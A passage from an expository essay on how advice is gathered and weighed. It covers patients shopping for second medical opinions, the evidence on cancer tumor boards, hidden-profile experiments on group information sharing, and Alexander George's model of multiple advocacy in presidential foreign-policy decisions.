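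Other studies show that many patients hope for a different answer. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* reports that 59% of patients who sought a second opinion at one neurological clinic hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment. At an eye hospital, 41% of those who sought one did so because the first doctor had said that no treatment was possible or that the outlook was poor. But patients who hope for a different answer don't necessarily keep consulting doctors until they get it. Anyone told that they will lose their sight would want a second doctor to disagree, but most would presumably believe one who agreed with the first. To count the patients who do keep going until they get the answer they want, researchers would have to record how many doctors each patient consulted and why the patient stopped. Olver and colleagues asked only whether patients had ever consulted another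 doctor, and why.

From the outside, shopping for a preferred answer can look like a reasonable search for a better-informed doctor. The Israeli patients who wanted a sub-specialist had good reason to keep looking after the first opinion, and so does a patient whose doctor has seen only two cases of a rare tumor. But these patients choose the next doctor for what that doctor knows, and they would take an unwelcome answer seriously. Patients can check whether they are shopping by asking themselves before the appointment, "What will I do if this doctor agrees with the last one?" If they would book another appointment, the consultation can't change their minds.

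A man who understands the risks of surgery and of monitoring his cancer, and prefers surgery, may reasonably look for a surgeon who will operate. He is acting on his own preference, which needs no further evidence. But the surgeon's agreement doesn't prove that surgery was medically the better choice.

Patients also find it hard to know which doctor to believe. The Israeli doctors interviewed for *Orthopedic surgeons' and neurologists' attitudes towards second opinions* wanted better ways to direct patients to a suitable consultant and to help them choose between two opinions. Without such help, a patient with two conflicting opinions may well pick the one they like better.

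### One doctor in five

Suppose that one doctor in five would endorse the treatment a patient wants, and that the doctors judge independently. A patient who asks five doctors has a 67% chance of finding at least one who agrees, since the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With two doctors the chance of finding one who agrees is 36%, and with ten it is 89%. A patient with enough time and money can therefore find support for a treatment that four doctors in five would advise against.

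To see how much that support should count, suppose the treatment is equally likely to be right or wrong for this patient, and that three in five doctors would endorse it if it is right and one in five if it is wrong.

| What the patient reports | Chance that the treatment is right |
|---|---|
| The only doctor consulted endorsed it | 75% |
| At least one of five doctors endorsed it | 60% |
| Four doctors refused and one endorsed it | 16% |

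The 75% is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2). For the shopper, at least one of five doctors will endorse the treatment 99% of the time if it is right and 67% of the time if it is wrong, which gives 99 ÷ (99 + 67) = 60%. Finding a supporter is weak evidence for the treatment because the patient would probably have found one even if it were wrong. The full record of four refusals and one endorsement is much stronger evidence, and it counts heavily against the treatment.

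The doctor who agreed may have examined the patient carefully without knowing about the other four doctors, so their errors may be independent of the others'. But the patient chose which opinion to keep based on its conclusion, so the endorsement mostly reflects the patient's own wish and can't count as independent evidence for the treatment.

A patient who decides in advance to ask five doctors, and gives each answer equal weight, has excellent evidence. The evidence is weaker if the patient stops at the first welcome answer or forgets the others. A new doctor could guard against this by asking, preferably after forming an opinion, how many other doctors the patient has seen and what they advised.

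Shared standards make it harder to shop for a preferred answer. If all five doctors follow the same guideline, they will tend to agree. In the extreme case, where all of them endorse the treatment or all refuse it, the shopper's chance of getting the preferred answer stays at 20% however many they visit. For the same reason, a patient who sincerely wants advice learns little from the second of these doctors.

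Shopping can also take far fewer appointments than this example suggests. A patient who already knows which clinic favors the treatment needs only one, and can then truthfully say that the first doctor they asked agreed. There will be no refusals on record to raise doubts.

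## Tumor boards: advice reached by discussion

Patients who consult several doctors in turn have to weigh the answers themselves, and may ignore the unwelcome ones. A tumor board, like the one that gave the second opinions in Erlangen, weighs the opinions for them. Its members usually meet every week and agree on advice for each patient. Many hospitals call this a multidisciplinary team meeting. Boards are common. In *Global Practice and Efficiency of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards*, El Saghir, Charara and colleagues (2015) surveyed members of the American Society of Clinical Oncology who worked outside the United States, and 86% of the 501 who replied took part in one. However, the survey went to 5,357 members, and those who attend boards may have been more willing to answer.

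### How a case moves through a board

*The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients* (Garcia, Spruill and colleagues, 2018) describes the breast cancer board at the Medical University of South Carolina. Before the board meets, specialist radiologists and pathologists re-read the scans and slides that patients bring from other hospitals. The radiologists do this in their own conference and can order more scans or biopsies. The doctor who received the referral, usually a surgeon, then presents the patient to the board. Its members are surgeons, medical oncologists (who treat cancer with drugs), radiation oncologists, radiologists, pathologists, a genetic counselor and nurse navigators, who guide patients through their care.

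Other boards have fewer specialties. *Multidisciplinary Cancer Management of Colorectal Cancer in Tikur Anbessa Specialized Hospital, Ethiopia* describes a hospital where oncologists presented most of the patients and pathologists did not take part.

Tumor boards often have little time for each patient. A board with an hour for 20 patients can give each three minutes, which is enough to confirm a routine plan but not to work through a difficult one. *The Improved Effects of a Multidisciplinary Team* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) lists the time spent on each patient among the features that separate well-organized boards from disorganized ones.

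Someone then records the advice, and the treating doctor takes it to the patient, who can refuse it. Record-keeping is weak at many hospitals. Only 72 of the 137 Indian hospitals in *Profiling of tumour board characteristics and functioning for cancer care* had a designated secretariat for their boards, and the Ethiopian hospital documented its findings poorly.

### Several specialists, one answer

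A board draws on more raw information than any single doctor has. The pathologist has seen the slides, the radiologist has seen the scans and the surgeon has examined the patient. The members' incentives also differ to some extent, since surgeons and radiation oncologists provide different treatments. But they usually work for the same hospital, which gains if the patient stays for treatment of any kind.

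The members' opinions are not independent. They all hear the same presentation, so if the presenter forgets to mention a weak heart, the whole board may recommend an operation that the patient is unlikely to survive. Later speakers have also heard the earlier ones. The board then gives a single recommendation, and the patient may never learn that two members preferred another treatment, even though disagreement was a useful warning of error in the skin biopsy studies.

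A patient who hears that eight specialists recommended chemotherapy should therefore count this as one well-informed opinion rather than eight. A board at another hospital, with its own presenter and its own reading of the slides, could provide a second opinion.

### Re-reading and discussion

Garcia and colleagues studied 70 patients who came to the South Carolina center in 2015 and 2016 with breast cancer that another institution had diagnosed. The diagnosis changed for 30 (43%). Extra scans and biopsies revealed more cancer in 16 patients, ten in the same breast, one in the other breast and five in the armpit lymph nodes. For the other 14, the pathologists read the existing slides differently.

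None of these changes obviously needed a discussion between specialties. Twelve of the patients had arrived without an ultrasound of the armpit, which a breast radiologist working alone could have ordered. The ultrasounds they then received led to the discovery of all five lymph node cancers. Every patient had both the re-reading and the meeting, so the study can't show what the meeting added. It also didn't examine whether treatment changed, because many of the outside records did not state a clear plan.

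The center had better resources than most of the places where its patients got their first opinions. Only six of the 70 patients came from another academic medical center, and about a third came from medically underserved areas. This may explain why the center's rate was much higher than the 0 to 13% that Garcia and colleagues found in earlier studies.

Later summaries can overstate the meeting's contribution. *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care*, a 2022 review, describes the extra scans and biopsies as following the board's discussion. It also describes all 16 patients with additional cancer as having a previously undiagnosed metastasis, although 11 of them had another tumor in the breast.

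Another study that Garcia and colleagues cite followed 503 cases through a board. The radiology findings changed in 12 cases and the pathology in six, and about half of the patients in each group had come for a second opinion. Boards that mostly discuss their own hospital's patients probably have few diagnoses to correct, because the board members' colleagues often did the first reading of the slides and scans.

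Discussion is more likely to affect treatment, because surgeons, medical oncologists and radiation oncologists have to choose between their methods or combine them. *The effect of multidisciplinary team care on cancer management* covers an American study of 269 patients with urological cancers who came to a large institution after a diagnosis elsewhere. After the board's review, the diagnosis changed in 23% of the bladder cancer cases and the treatment in 44%. At least 21% of the bladder cancer patients therefore got a new treatment plan for the same diagnosis. But one good specialist at the same institution might have made many of these changes without a meeting.

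The share of plans that boards change varies widely. *Impact of GI Tumor Board on Patient Management and Adherence to Guidelines* cites earlier studies in which boards changed 11% and 20% of plans. *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026) reports changes in 25.7% of 413 cases at a Brazilian hospital, and in 40% of lung cancer cases and 26% of esophageal cancer cases at a weekly chest cancer board. These discrepancy rates, like those for individual doctors, don't show whether the new plans were better.

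### Veterans' hospitals and Glasgow

Two large studies compared the survival of patients treated with and without tumor boards and reached different conclusions. In *Tumor Boards and the Quality of Cancer Care*, Keating, Landrum and colleagues (2013) surveyed 138 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals about their boards and linked the answers to the records of patients diagnosed from 2001 to 2004. A quarter of the hospitals had no board.

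Only seven of 27 measures of care and survival were associated with whether a hospital had a board, some in an unexpected direction. For example, hospitals with a board for blood cancers were less likely than hospitals with no board to give lymphoma patients a recommended drug that supports white blood cells during chemotherapy (39% against 56%). With 27 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two apparent associations at the usual 5% threshold. Only one association remained after correcting for this. Patients with limited-stage small cell lung cancer received both chemotherapy and radiation about 62% of the time at hospitals with a board and 28% at those without.

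Survival differed little between hospitals with and without tumor boards. The ASCO Post's *Study Shows Little Association of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards with Measures of Care* reports that three-year survival for colon cancer was 57.5% at hospitals with no board, 58.2% at those with a general board and 60.2% at those with a colorectal board. For the most common type of lung cancer, one-year survival was 41.3%, 39.5% and 41.0% respectively.

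The Scottish study, *Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival* (Kesson, Allardice and colleagues, 2012), compared the Glasgow area with neighboring areas before and after October 1995, when the health board introduced multidisciplinary teams throughout the Glasgow area. The neighboring areas made no formal change. In the early 1990s, survival from breast cancer had varied between Glasgow's hospitals, and the one with the best results treated patients in a multidisciplinary way.

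Before the change, deaths from breast cancer were 11% higher in Glasgow than in the neighboring areas, after adjustment for age, deprivation and year of diagnosis. Afterward they were 18% lower. Deaths from all causes were about the same in both areas before the change and 11% lower in Glasgow afterward.

| | Keating and colleagues | Kesson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | US veterans with several types of cancer | 13,722 Scottish women with breast cancer |
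| Comparison | Hospitals with and without a board | Glasgow and neighboring areas, before and after 1995 |
| What differed | Whether the hospital had a board | Meetings, specialist surgeons, guidelines, audits and fewer hospitals |
| Survival | No significant difference | Five-year breast cancer survival rose 7.9 points in Glasgow and 2.3 points elsewhere |

The Glasgow design is stronger in one respect, because the neighboring areas show roughly how much survival would have risen without the new teams as treatment improved everywhere in the 1990s. The teams also treated all the area's patients, so doctors could not pick the healthiest for discussion.

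But Glasgow introduced more than a weekly meeting. The leader of each of its five teams performed more than 50 breast cancer operations a year, and doctors outside the five centers who operated on few patients could no longer treat the disease. The surgeon whose patients had the best survival wrote the guidelines, and the lead doctors regularly discussed audit results with the director of public health. That surgeon and the director both co-wrote the study, although its data came from a national registry. Before 1995, five-year survival at Glasgow's hospitals ranged from 36.7% to 76.8%; afterward, it ranged from 78.5% to 80.2%. Moving patients away from the weakest hospitals would have raised average survival even if the teams had never met.

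Kesson and colleagues doubt that specialist surgeons explain the whole improvement, since some Glasgow women already had one before 1995. But they note that the improvement was about the same size as the benefit of a specialist surgeon in an earlier Scottish study. The improvement was concentrated in women aged 65 and over, with no significant effect in younger women. If, as the researchers suggest, the guidelines gave doctors more confidence to treat older patients actively, that effect could have occurred without meetings.

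The American study, on the other hand, could have missed a real benefit. It recorded whether a hospital had a board, not whether the board discussed a particular patient. If boards discussed a third of patients and raised those patients' survival by five percentage points, the hospital's average would rise by only 1.7 points. The colon cancer results are compatible with a difference that small. Keating and colleagues acknowledged that boards might differ in quality, which would make counting them uninformative. They also had too few breast cancer patients to assess, so the two studies don't contradict each other on any one disease.

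Kehl, Landrum and colleagues (2015) came closer to measuring use in *Tumor Board Participation Among Physicians*, which compared 4,620 patients with lung or colorectal cancer by whether their doctors attended a board every week. Weekly attendance was not associated with longer survival overall. Patients with early lung cancer had 2.9 times the odds of surgery intended to cure if their doctors attended weekly, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 6.8. Doctors who attend every week may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

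Together, these studies support concentrating cancer care in specialist teams with shared guidelines and audits. They provide much weaker evidence that the discussion itself lengthens lives.

### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews are more favorable to boards. In the breast cancer review *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes*, eight of 11 studies found better survival and two found no benefit. *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* cites an analysis of 20 lung cancer studies in which the death rate was 37% lower among patients whose cases were discussed at a meeting.

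That is a very large effect for a meeting, and selection bias probably accounts for some of it. A patient who dies ten days after diagnosis may never be discussed at a weekly meeting, so the group without a discussion includes many of the sickest patients. Doctors may also leave out patients who are too frail for treatment. Counting favorable studies doesn't solve this problem, because the same bias can affect most of them.

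Studies that compare a hospital before and after it set up a board have a different weakness, which is that the later patients may differ from the earlier ones. In one study of inoperable lung cancer described in the 2026 overview, median survival rose from 3.2 to 6.6 months and the share of patients who received chemotherapy rose from 7% to 23%. Only 16 more patients in 100 received the drugs, so the drugs seem unlikely to have doubled the median. The mix of patients may have changed, and there was no neighboring area for comparison, as there was in Scotland.

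Boards can help only if doctors and patients follow their advice. The breast cancer review found that treatment matched the board's recommendation in anywhere from 17% to 93% of cases. *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations and Its Association with Survival* (2025) followed 458 colorectal cancer patients. Median survival was 78 months for the 406 whose treatment followed the recommendation and 65 months for the 52 whose treatment did not. The difference remained after adjustment for cancer stage and general fitness, but patients who decline treatment may differ in ways that hospital records don't capture.

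In both this study and the breast cancer review, the most common reason for departing from the advice was the patient's preference. Some patients presumably decide only when they hear the recommendation. In other cases, a nurse or family doctor may already have known that the patient would refuse chemotherapy, but nobody told the board.

### How a discussion can lose information

Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), a study in which groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, and B and C had four each. In some groups, every member received all the facts. In others, the members together had all the facts, but each saw a misleading selection, an arrangement now called a hidden profile. One version made B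 look best.

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A, full profile | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Candidate A, as each member saw him | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Candidate B, full profile | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Candidate B, as each member saw him | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each member held two positive facts about A that the others did not have, so the group could have discovered his advantage by sharing them. The researchers had warned the students that others might have information they lacked. Of the groups with all the facts, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the groups with split facts. In the version shown in the table, discussion made the mistake more common, raising the share of students who preferred B from 61% to 75%.

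Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴). A fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to recall and argue for what supports their current preference. Neither effect requires anyone to hide information or to be afraid to speak. (Groupthink, in which a close-knit group suppresses its doubts, is a separate problem that a later section covers.)

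Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three choose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Tumor boards are partly protected against overlooking facts that only one member knows, because everyone expects the pathologist to describe the slides and the radiologist to describe the scans. They are more likely to miss information that no particular member is expected to report, such as that the patient lives alone and can't travel to daily radiation treatment.

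The person who knows this may also be reluctant to speak. In a Brazilian survey of 206 professionals described in the 2026 overview, 91.6% believed that boards improve outcomes, but 21.1% of physicians and 32.7% of other staff hesitated to speak up. At the Ethiopian hospital, oncologists presented most of the cases, but surgeons and radiologists were essential to the discussions and final plans. These studies show who is likely to dominate a meeting, but not how often a silent member knew something that would have changed the advice.

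### Remedies

One remedy is to have members prepare separately. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of the laboratory research, reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. It also recommends that members know one another's expertise. Tumor boards largely achieve this by inviting people by specialty.

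The same summary reports that groups whose members disagree discuss more of the information that only some of them have. Stasser and Titus had expected this too, and tested it by giving half of each group facts that favored B and the other half facts that favored C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups whose members all had facts favoring B, a difference that could be due to chance. All seven split-fact groups that chose A had at least two members who preferred him from the start. Having a member who already favors the better option may therefore matter more than disagreement itself.

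How a group understands its task could also matter. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes an experiment in which students discussed a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, and others believed they did not. The idea was that people search harder for missing facts when they think there is a correct answer to find. This could apply to a board settling a diagnosis, but less so to one choosing between two reasonable treatments.

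The most practical change to tumor boards would be for each specialist to write down a recommendation, and any fact the others may not know, before hearing the presentation. This extends the blind reading followed by discussion that Kerr and colleagues proposed for biopsies. It would take time, so a board might reserve it for difficult cases. The laboratory results make it promising, but they come from groups without patients, hierarchies or a list of 20 cases to finish. As with biopsies, the notes would preserve any disagreement, so the treating doctor could tell the patient if, for example, the surgeon had recommended operating and the radiation oncologist had recommended radiation first.

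## Alexander George's model of multiple advocacy

In his model of multiple advocacy, Alexander George wanted presidents to hear their advisers disagree before deciding. A tumor board, by contrast, combines its members' opinions into one recommendation before the patient hears any of them. George's model depends on the debate bringing out the options, facts and objections that matter to the choice. Because the leader doesn't count votes, the model doesn't require most advisers to be right, as Condorcet's theorem does.

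George, who taught at Stanford University, wrote with President Nixon's way of making foreign policy in mind. Nixon had concentrated the work in the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947 to advise the president. Henry Kissinger ran that staff as special assistant for national security affairs, a post now called national security adviser.

### Three other ways to organize advice

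Under centralized control, a White House staff collects studies from the departments and prepares the options itself. Kissinger had complained in 1968 about the effect of bureaucratic politics on policy. The system had some successes, and George cites the decision to renounce biological weapons as one. Only the Army really wanted to keep them, but neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense was willing to accept the consequences within the government of recommending a change. A White House demand for a formal study helped bring the question to Nixon.

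George doubted that a staff could replace the debate between departments. An analyst with no stake in an option may describe it accurately but has little reason to look for answers to objections. A staff can also include options for show, such as listing surrender and nuclear war beside the policy it favors, which leaves the president with only one real option. Several writers of the time, including the former NSC staff member Robert Johnson, warned of such "straw man" options.

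The opposite approach is to let agencies bargain with no one in charge. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called the broad form of this "partisan mutual adjustment", in which each party reacts to the others' moves, sometimes without ever communicating with them. Lindblom thought this could produce intelligent policy. But the strongest agency tends to win, whether or not it is the best informed. George quotes Henry Rowen's observation that bargaining power is "not necessarily highly correlated" with information. Lindblom conceded that bargaining in the wrong place accounted for some of the worst aspects of American government.

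A leader can also appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against a proposal whatever they believe. George thought little of this remedy on its own. He cites James Thomson's account of how officials "domesticated" the doubters on Vietnam, and George Reedy, once President Johnson's press secretary, was equally dismissive. Everyone in the room knows that a devil's advocate is playing a part, so they can listen politely and move on. (The next section but one covers experiments on assigned and sincere dissent.)

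George called multiple advocacy a "mixed system". The departments supply people who believe in different policies and have staffs to work out the details. The center makes sure the debate is fair but doesn't choose among the policies for the president.

### The president's tasks

In George's model, the president must find an advocate for each serious option, even out the advocates' resources, and find and correct malfunctions in the process before they affect the choice. The system also requires that weight, competence, information and staff not be too unevenly spread among the advocates, that the president or another senior official take part to keep the debate in order, and that there be enough time for debate.

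George counted access to the president, a reputation for having the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press as resources, along with staff and money. An official with all of these can win against a better argument. George therefore thought a planning group needed members with enough standing and skill to be effective, not just one person from each agency.

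A simple example shows why resources matter so much when advisers are partisan. Suppose some facts favor policy A and others favor policy B. Each advocate mentions 90% of the facts that help their own side and 20% of those that hurt it, and advisers choose their facts independently of one another.

| Who advises the president | Facts for A that come up | Facts for B that come up |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate of A | 90% | 20% |
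| Two advocates of A | 99% | 36% |
| One advocate of A and one of B | 92% | 92% |
| The same, but B's advocate has half the capacity | 91% | 56% |

Adding another supporter of A helps the president little, because he or she still misses nearly two-thirds of the case for B. With an opponent of A instead, the president hears 92% of the facts on each side (1 − 0.1 × 0.8), even though neither adviser is trying to be balanced. If B's advocate has a smaller staff and mentions only half as many facts, the president hears only 56% of the facts for B (1 − 0.8 × 0.55), and might not notice that one side was much less complete.

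Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, praised how Truman ran the NSC and compared its debates to those of a law court. George points out that this formal process suited Acheson, on whose special competence Truman relied. Acheson was much more critical of the informal group that advised Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis, where he had less influence. Because he did well in Truman's debates, he was not the best judge of whether they were fair.

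The president's participation matters because advocates left alone may deadlock or trade favors. George discusses an experiment in which Joseph Bower had 58 simulated committees, each made up of three Harvard business students, decide on investments. Members shared the same goals in some committees but not in others. Bower recognized that severe conflict could make agreement less likely. But his committees decided only by unanimity or majority, and George suggested that a leader who decides after hearing the arguments might keep the benefits of conflict without the deadlock. That guess is reasonable, but Bower's experiment didn't test it.

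The time that multiple advocacy requires is a harder problem. George thought that international crises put the most strain on multiple advocacy and also made it most important. In the simulations he cites, people under crisis conditions searched for and considered fewer courses of action. In other experiments, moderate stress improved the search. A president with three days can probably hold a useful debate if the advisers already know the subject, but a new team is unlikely to become expert in that time.

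### Nine ways the process goes wrong

George identified nine malfunctions from cases in which presidents decided whether to commit the country, intervene or escalate. He used "malfunction" to mean a failure of the decision-making process to do part of what a rational decision requires, such as examining alternatives. He restated the list in his 1980 book, *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy*.

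| Malfunction | Case |
|---|---|
| The president and advisers agree too readily on what the problem is and how to respond | Dominican Republic, 1965 |
| Advisers disagree, but their debate leaves out some relevant explanations or options | Vietnam, 1964–65 |
| Nobody argues for an unpopular option | Korea, June 1950 |
| Advisers settle their differences without the president's knowledge and present a unanimous recommendation | Multilateral force, 1964 |
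| Advisers agree among themselves that the president must face a hard decision, but nobody says so to the president | Korea, November 1950 |
| The president depends on a single channel of information | Bay of Pigs, 1961, and Dominican Republic, 1965 |
| Only a plan's supporters have examined its main assumptions | Bay of Pigs, 1961 |
| The president hears an adviser's objection but asks no qualified group to look into it | Vietnam under Kennedy |
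| The president is impressed by a consensus without finding out how firm it is or how advisers reached it | Bay of Pigs, 1961 |

The notes to George's article group their sources by case rather than by malfunction, so these pairings are approximate. They are least certain for Vietnam in 1964–65 and Korea in June 1950, each of which could illustrate either a narrow debate or a missing advocate.

Several of the malfunctions produce agreement that is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that the three independent advisers from the first section meet beforehand, adopt the majority's view and present it as unanimous. Their recommendation is then right 78.4% of the time, compared with 92.7% when all three reach the same view separately. The president can't tell the two kinds of agreement apart, and so gets no warning when the advisers initially disagreed.

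The multilateral force was a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries. Its supporters in the government had worked out their position before they confronted President Johnson with it, but his special assistant, McGeorge Bundy, intervened. George counts the episode among those in which multiple advocacy was useful, and it shows both how the process can go wrong and how it can be repaired.

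Johnson sent troops to the Dominican Republic during a revolt in April 1965. Washington did not deliberately seek another source of information until April 29, when the intervention was already under way. A debate at that point could have examined the advisers' reasoning but not the reports they relied on.

The diagnosis of what went wrong among Truman's advisers in November 1950, during the Korean War, depends on which historical account is used. Chinese troops had entered the war and then withdrawn from contact, while General MacArthur prepared an offensive toward the Chinese border. In the account by the political scientist Richard Neustadt, the advisers dreaded Chinese involvement but none of them urged Truman to change MacArthur's orders. Acheson and General Collins, the Army chief of staff, later qualified that account. George thinks the anxiety peaked around November 9 and then faded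 as days passed without fighting. By November 21, Acheson thought the orders should stand until MacArthur had tried his offensive. The Chinese attacked in force a few days later. On George's reading, the advisers failed to speak up early in the month, but by the end of it they had mostly come to share the general's optimism. Shared optimism would be a different malfunction from unspoken fear and would need a different remedy.

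George acknowledged that his evidence covered only one special, though important, class of decisions. He also separated the quality of a decision from its outcome, since unforeseeable events may ruin a good plan. The reviewers at Memorial Sloan Kettering judged a treatment plan by its expected results for the same reason. But this separation leaves George without a reference standard. Anyone who looks back at a disaster will find a warning that somebody ignored, and counting malfunctions in disasters doesn't show how often they occur before successes.

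A debate can also be vigorous without being well informed. In 1954, when President Eisenhower decided not to intervene in Indochina, George found multiple advocacy unusually effective. Yet he concluded that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what they said. The exception, a detailed study by General Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, seems to have arrived after Eisenhower had decided. (A later section covers Eisenhower's advisers.)

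### The custodian-manager

Presidents don't have the time to check every debate for nine kinds of failure. George gave that job to the special assistant for national security affairs, as custodian-manager of the process. This official would find an advocate for an option that had none, ask for a second source of information, or warn the president that a consensus was weaker than it looked.

George argued that the custodian should not take on four other jobs: advising the president on policy, defending existing policies in public, guarding the president's personal power, and carrying out decisions. Each gives the custodian an interest in how the debate ends. A custodian who also gives policy advice can easily favor papers they agree with when deciding which ones reach the president. One who has defended a policy on television has a reason to keep doubts about it off the agenda. One who looks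 after the president's political standing may hold back a sound option that would be embarrassing. And one who carries out a policy would be reporting on their own work.

Eisenhower's first special assistant, Robert Cutler, came closest to the role. According to Johnson, the former NSC staff member, Eisenhower's special assistants were the president's agents in running the NSC system and, with one exception, were not experts in foreign affairs or defense. Bundy, who served Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, had a harder time combining his duties. George cites a very critical source saying that Bundy favored the Dominican intervention. If so, he could not easily have protected the president's options.

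Observers also disagree about why Bundy intervened on the multilateral force. In one account, he was protecting the president's freedom to choose. Others describe him as a concealed opponent of the plan who had waited for his chance. The president may have benefited either way, but the disagreement is a problem for the model, which works only if the other advisers trust the custodian. If close observers can't tell a neutral custodian from a partisan one, those advisers can't either.

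### Independence, incentives and raw information

Multiple advocacy does not make advisers independent, because they hear one another, read many of the same reports and may change their views during the debate. But they usually arrive with positions that their departments prepared separately, which gives them some of the protection that the written notes proposed for tumor boards would provide.

George cites Martin Landau, who argued that overlap between government agencies isn't always wasteful. Landau drew on mathematical results showing that a system with duplicate parts can be more reliable than any one of them. This works only if the duplicates don't all fail at once, as two departments might if they relied on the same source in a foreign capital.

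Multiple advocacy relies much more than medical second opinions do on advisers having different incentives. Medicine usually tries to find a second doctor with nothing to gain, as in the German law that stops that doctor from profiting from the patient. George accepted that every adviser wanted something and tried to set their interests against one another. This works only if the interests actually point in different directions. A navy and an air force may disagree about which should carry out an attack while both favor attacking. Few agencies get a larger budget when the country does nothing, so restraint may often lack a natural advocate.

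Many scholars of bureaucratic politics hold that advisers' recommendations follow from the departments they represent, so a president who invites every agency automatically gets a range of opinion. Others think that lasting personal beliefs, for example about the use of force, matter more. If so, a president who appoints hawks to every agency will hear much the same opinion from each.

The model is weakest on access to raw information. A president hears summaries argued by advocates, each of whom may have seen only their own department's reports. George proposed spreading information more evenly and adding an analytical staff, reporting directly to the president, that could check the advocates' partisan analyses. Like the custodian, that staff would be powerful, and others would find it hard to catch its mistakes.

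### Destler's objections and George's reply

I. M. Destler, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, responded to George in *Comment* (1972), subtitled "Some 'Limits and Costs'". His main objection was that George had defined the custodian's job carefully but paid very little attention to how its holder would get the power to do it. Older reform proposals, such as Nelson Rockefeller's "First Secretary of the Government", had the same flaw. Cutler was not a reassuring example either, since his influence seemed to have been far smaller than George's custodian would need.

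Destler's objection describes a real dilemma. A secretary of defense will give up time and information to a custodian only if the president trusts the custodian. But presidents ask people they trust what to do. The qualities that would make a custodian effective therefore also tend to turn the custodian into an adviser. Destler admitted that neither he nor anyone else could measure leverage well enough to predict whether such an official would succeed, so his objection is also a judgment rather than a finding.

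Destler also drew attention to what happens after the decision. He quoted a newspaper profile in which Kissinger called the idea that a presidential order is consistently followed "nonsense" and said he had to spend considerable time seeing that such orders were carried out as the president intended. George's custodian could not do this, because carrying out decisions is one of the four jobs forbidden to the custodian. A fair debate may therefore change little if the department that lost the argument then controls the policy.

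Debate also has drawbacks for the president. Destler cites Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's close adviser, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between conflicting advisers. Overruling a cabinet officer in front of colleagues can weaken that officer. Sorensen thought a president would therefore be slow to do it, and would listen more to the person who must carry out the decision than to a "kibitzer" (an onlooker who offers unwanted advice). A system meant for weighing arguments on their merits could then favor the adviser with the most to lose. Destler himself preferred a team of senior officials, mostly from the State Department and headed by the secretary of state, who could respond to the president and also influence daily operations.

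George replied to Destler in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler* (1972). He named six episodes in which multiple advocacy seemed to have been useful. Indochina in 1954, the multilateral force and the Cuban missile crisis came from his article, and the others were the 1954–55 and 1958 crises over islands near Taiwan and the 1961 crisis over Laos. He also said Destler had not answered most of his criticisms of the Nixon system. These were the costs of so much centralization, the limits of a search for "pure" options with no advocate, the conflict between the special assistant's roles, and the danger that tight presidential control would make policy-making more closed and strengthen the president against Congress.

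The six episodes are weaker evidence than they look. In the three that he added, George credits advocacy with curbing a questionable option, so they show at most that debate can stop a president from acting. They don't show whether debate would help a president take a bold step that was right. Calling an option questionable also requires judging what would have happened if the president had chosen it. But wars are hard to reverse, and George had already argued that quality should count most in decisions of that kind. A process that errs toward caution may suit such decisions.

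George had shown that the Nixon system gave one official conflicting roles, and Destler had shown that an official without those roles might be too weak. Both can be right, so George's reply leaves the question of leverage open.

### The revisions of 1980 and 2002

In *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy*, George placed multiple advocacy within a broader account of what good decisions require. He listed five tasks for any advisory process. It should gather and analyze enough information to diagnose the problem, bring out all the main values at stake, search widely for options and weigh their consequences, consider how each option would be carried out, and watch for signs that a policy is failing. A government can perform these tasks without multiple advocacy, so they are a better standard for comparing advisory systems than whether each has a custodian.

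He also gave more weight to time and political support. A better-reasoned decision may take too long or lose the support of officials and legislators the president needs, so a president has to weigh the quality of a decision against both. Presidents also differ in personality. Some want to hear a quarrel and others find it intolerable, so a single design can't suit them all.

In *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), George and Eric Stern reviewed three decades of research. They described presidents as trying to avoid both excessive conformity and destructive conflict among their advisers. They viewed the devil's advocate more favorably than George had in 1972, and thought the role could help encourage diverse views despite serious practical difficulties. They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped improve decisions and uncover avoidable errors.

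They also found that governments had applied the model unevenly, which made it difficult to evaluate. If a president uses only half of the model and the decision turns out badly, it is unclear whether the model or its incomplete use was at fault. Studies that counted tumor boards without measuring their quality had a similar problem.

### A test on the Carter administration

Alexander Moens looked for a government that had come close to following the model. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, a 1988 doctoral thesis, he settled on the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency. He studied four issues:

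- the "Deep Cuts" proposal of 1977, which sought much larger reductions in American and Soviet nuclear weapons than the two sides had been discussing
- the war in the Horn of Africa between Ethiopia and Somalia
- the establishment of full diplomatic relations with China
- the fall of the Shah of Iran

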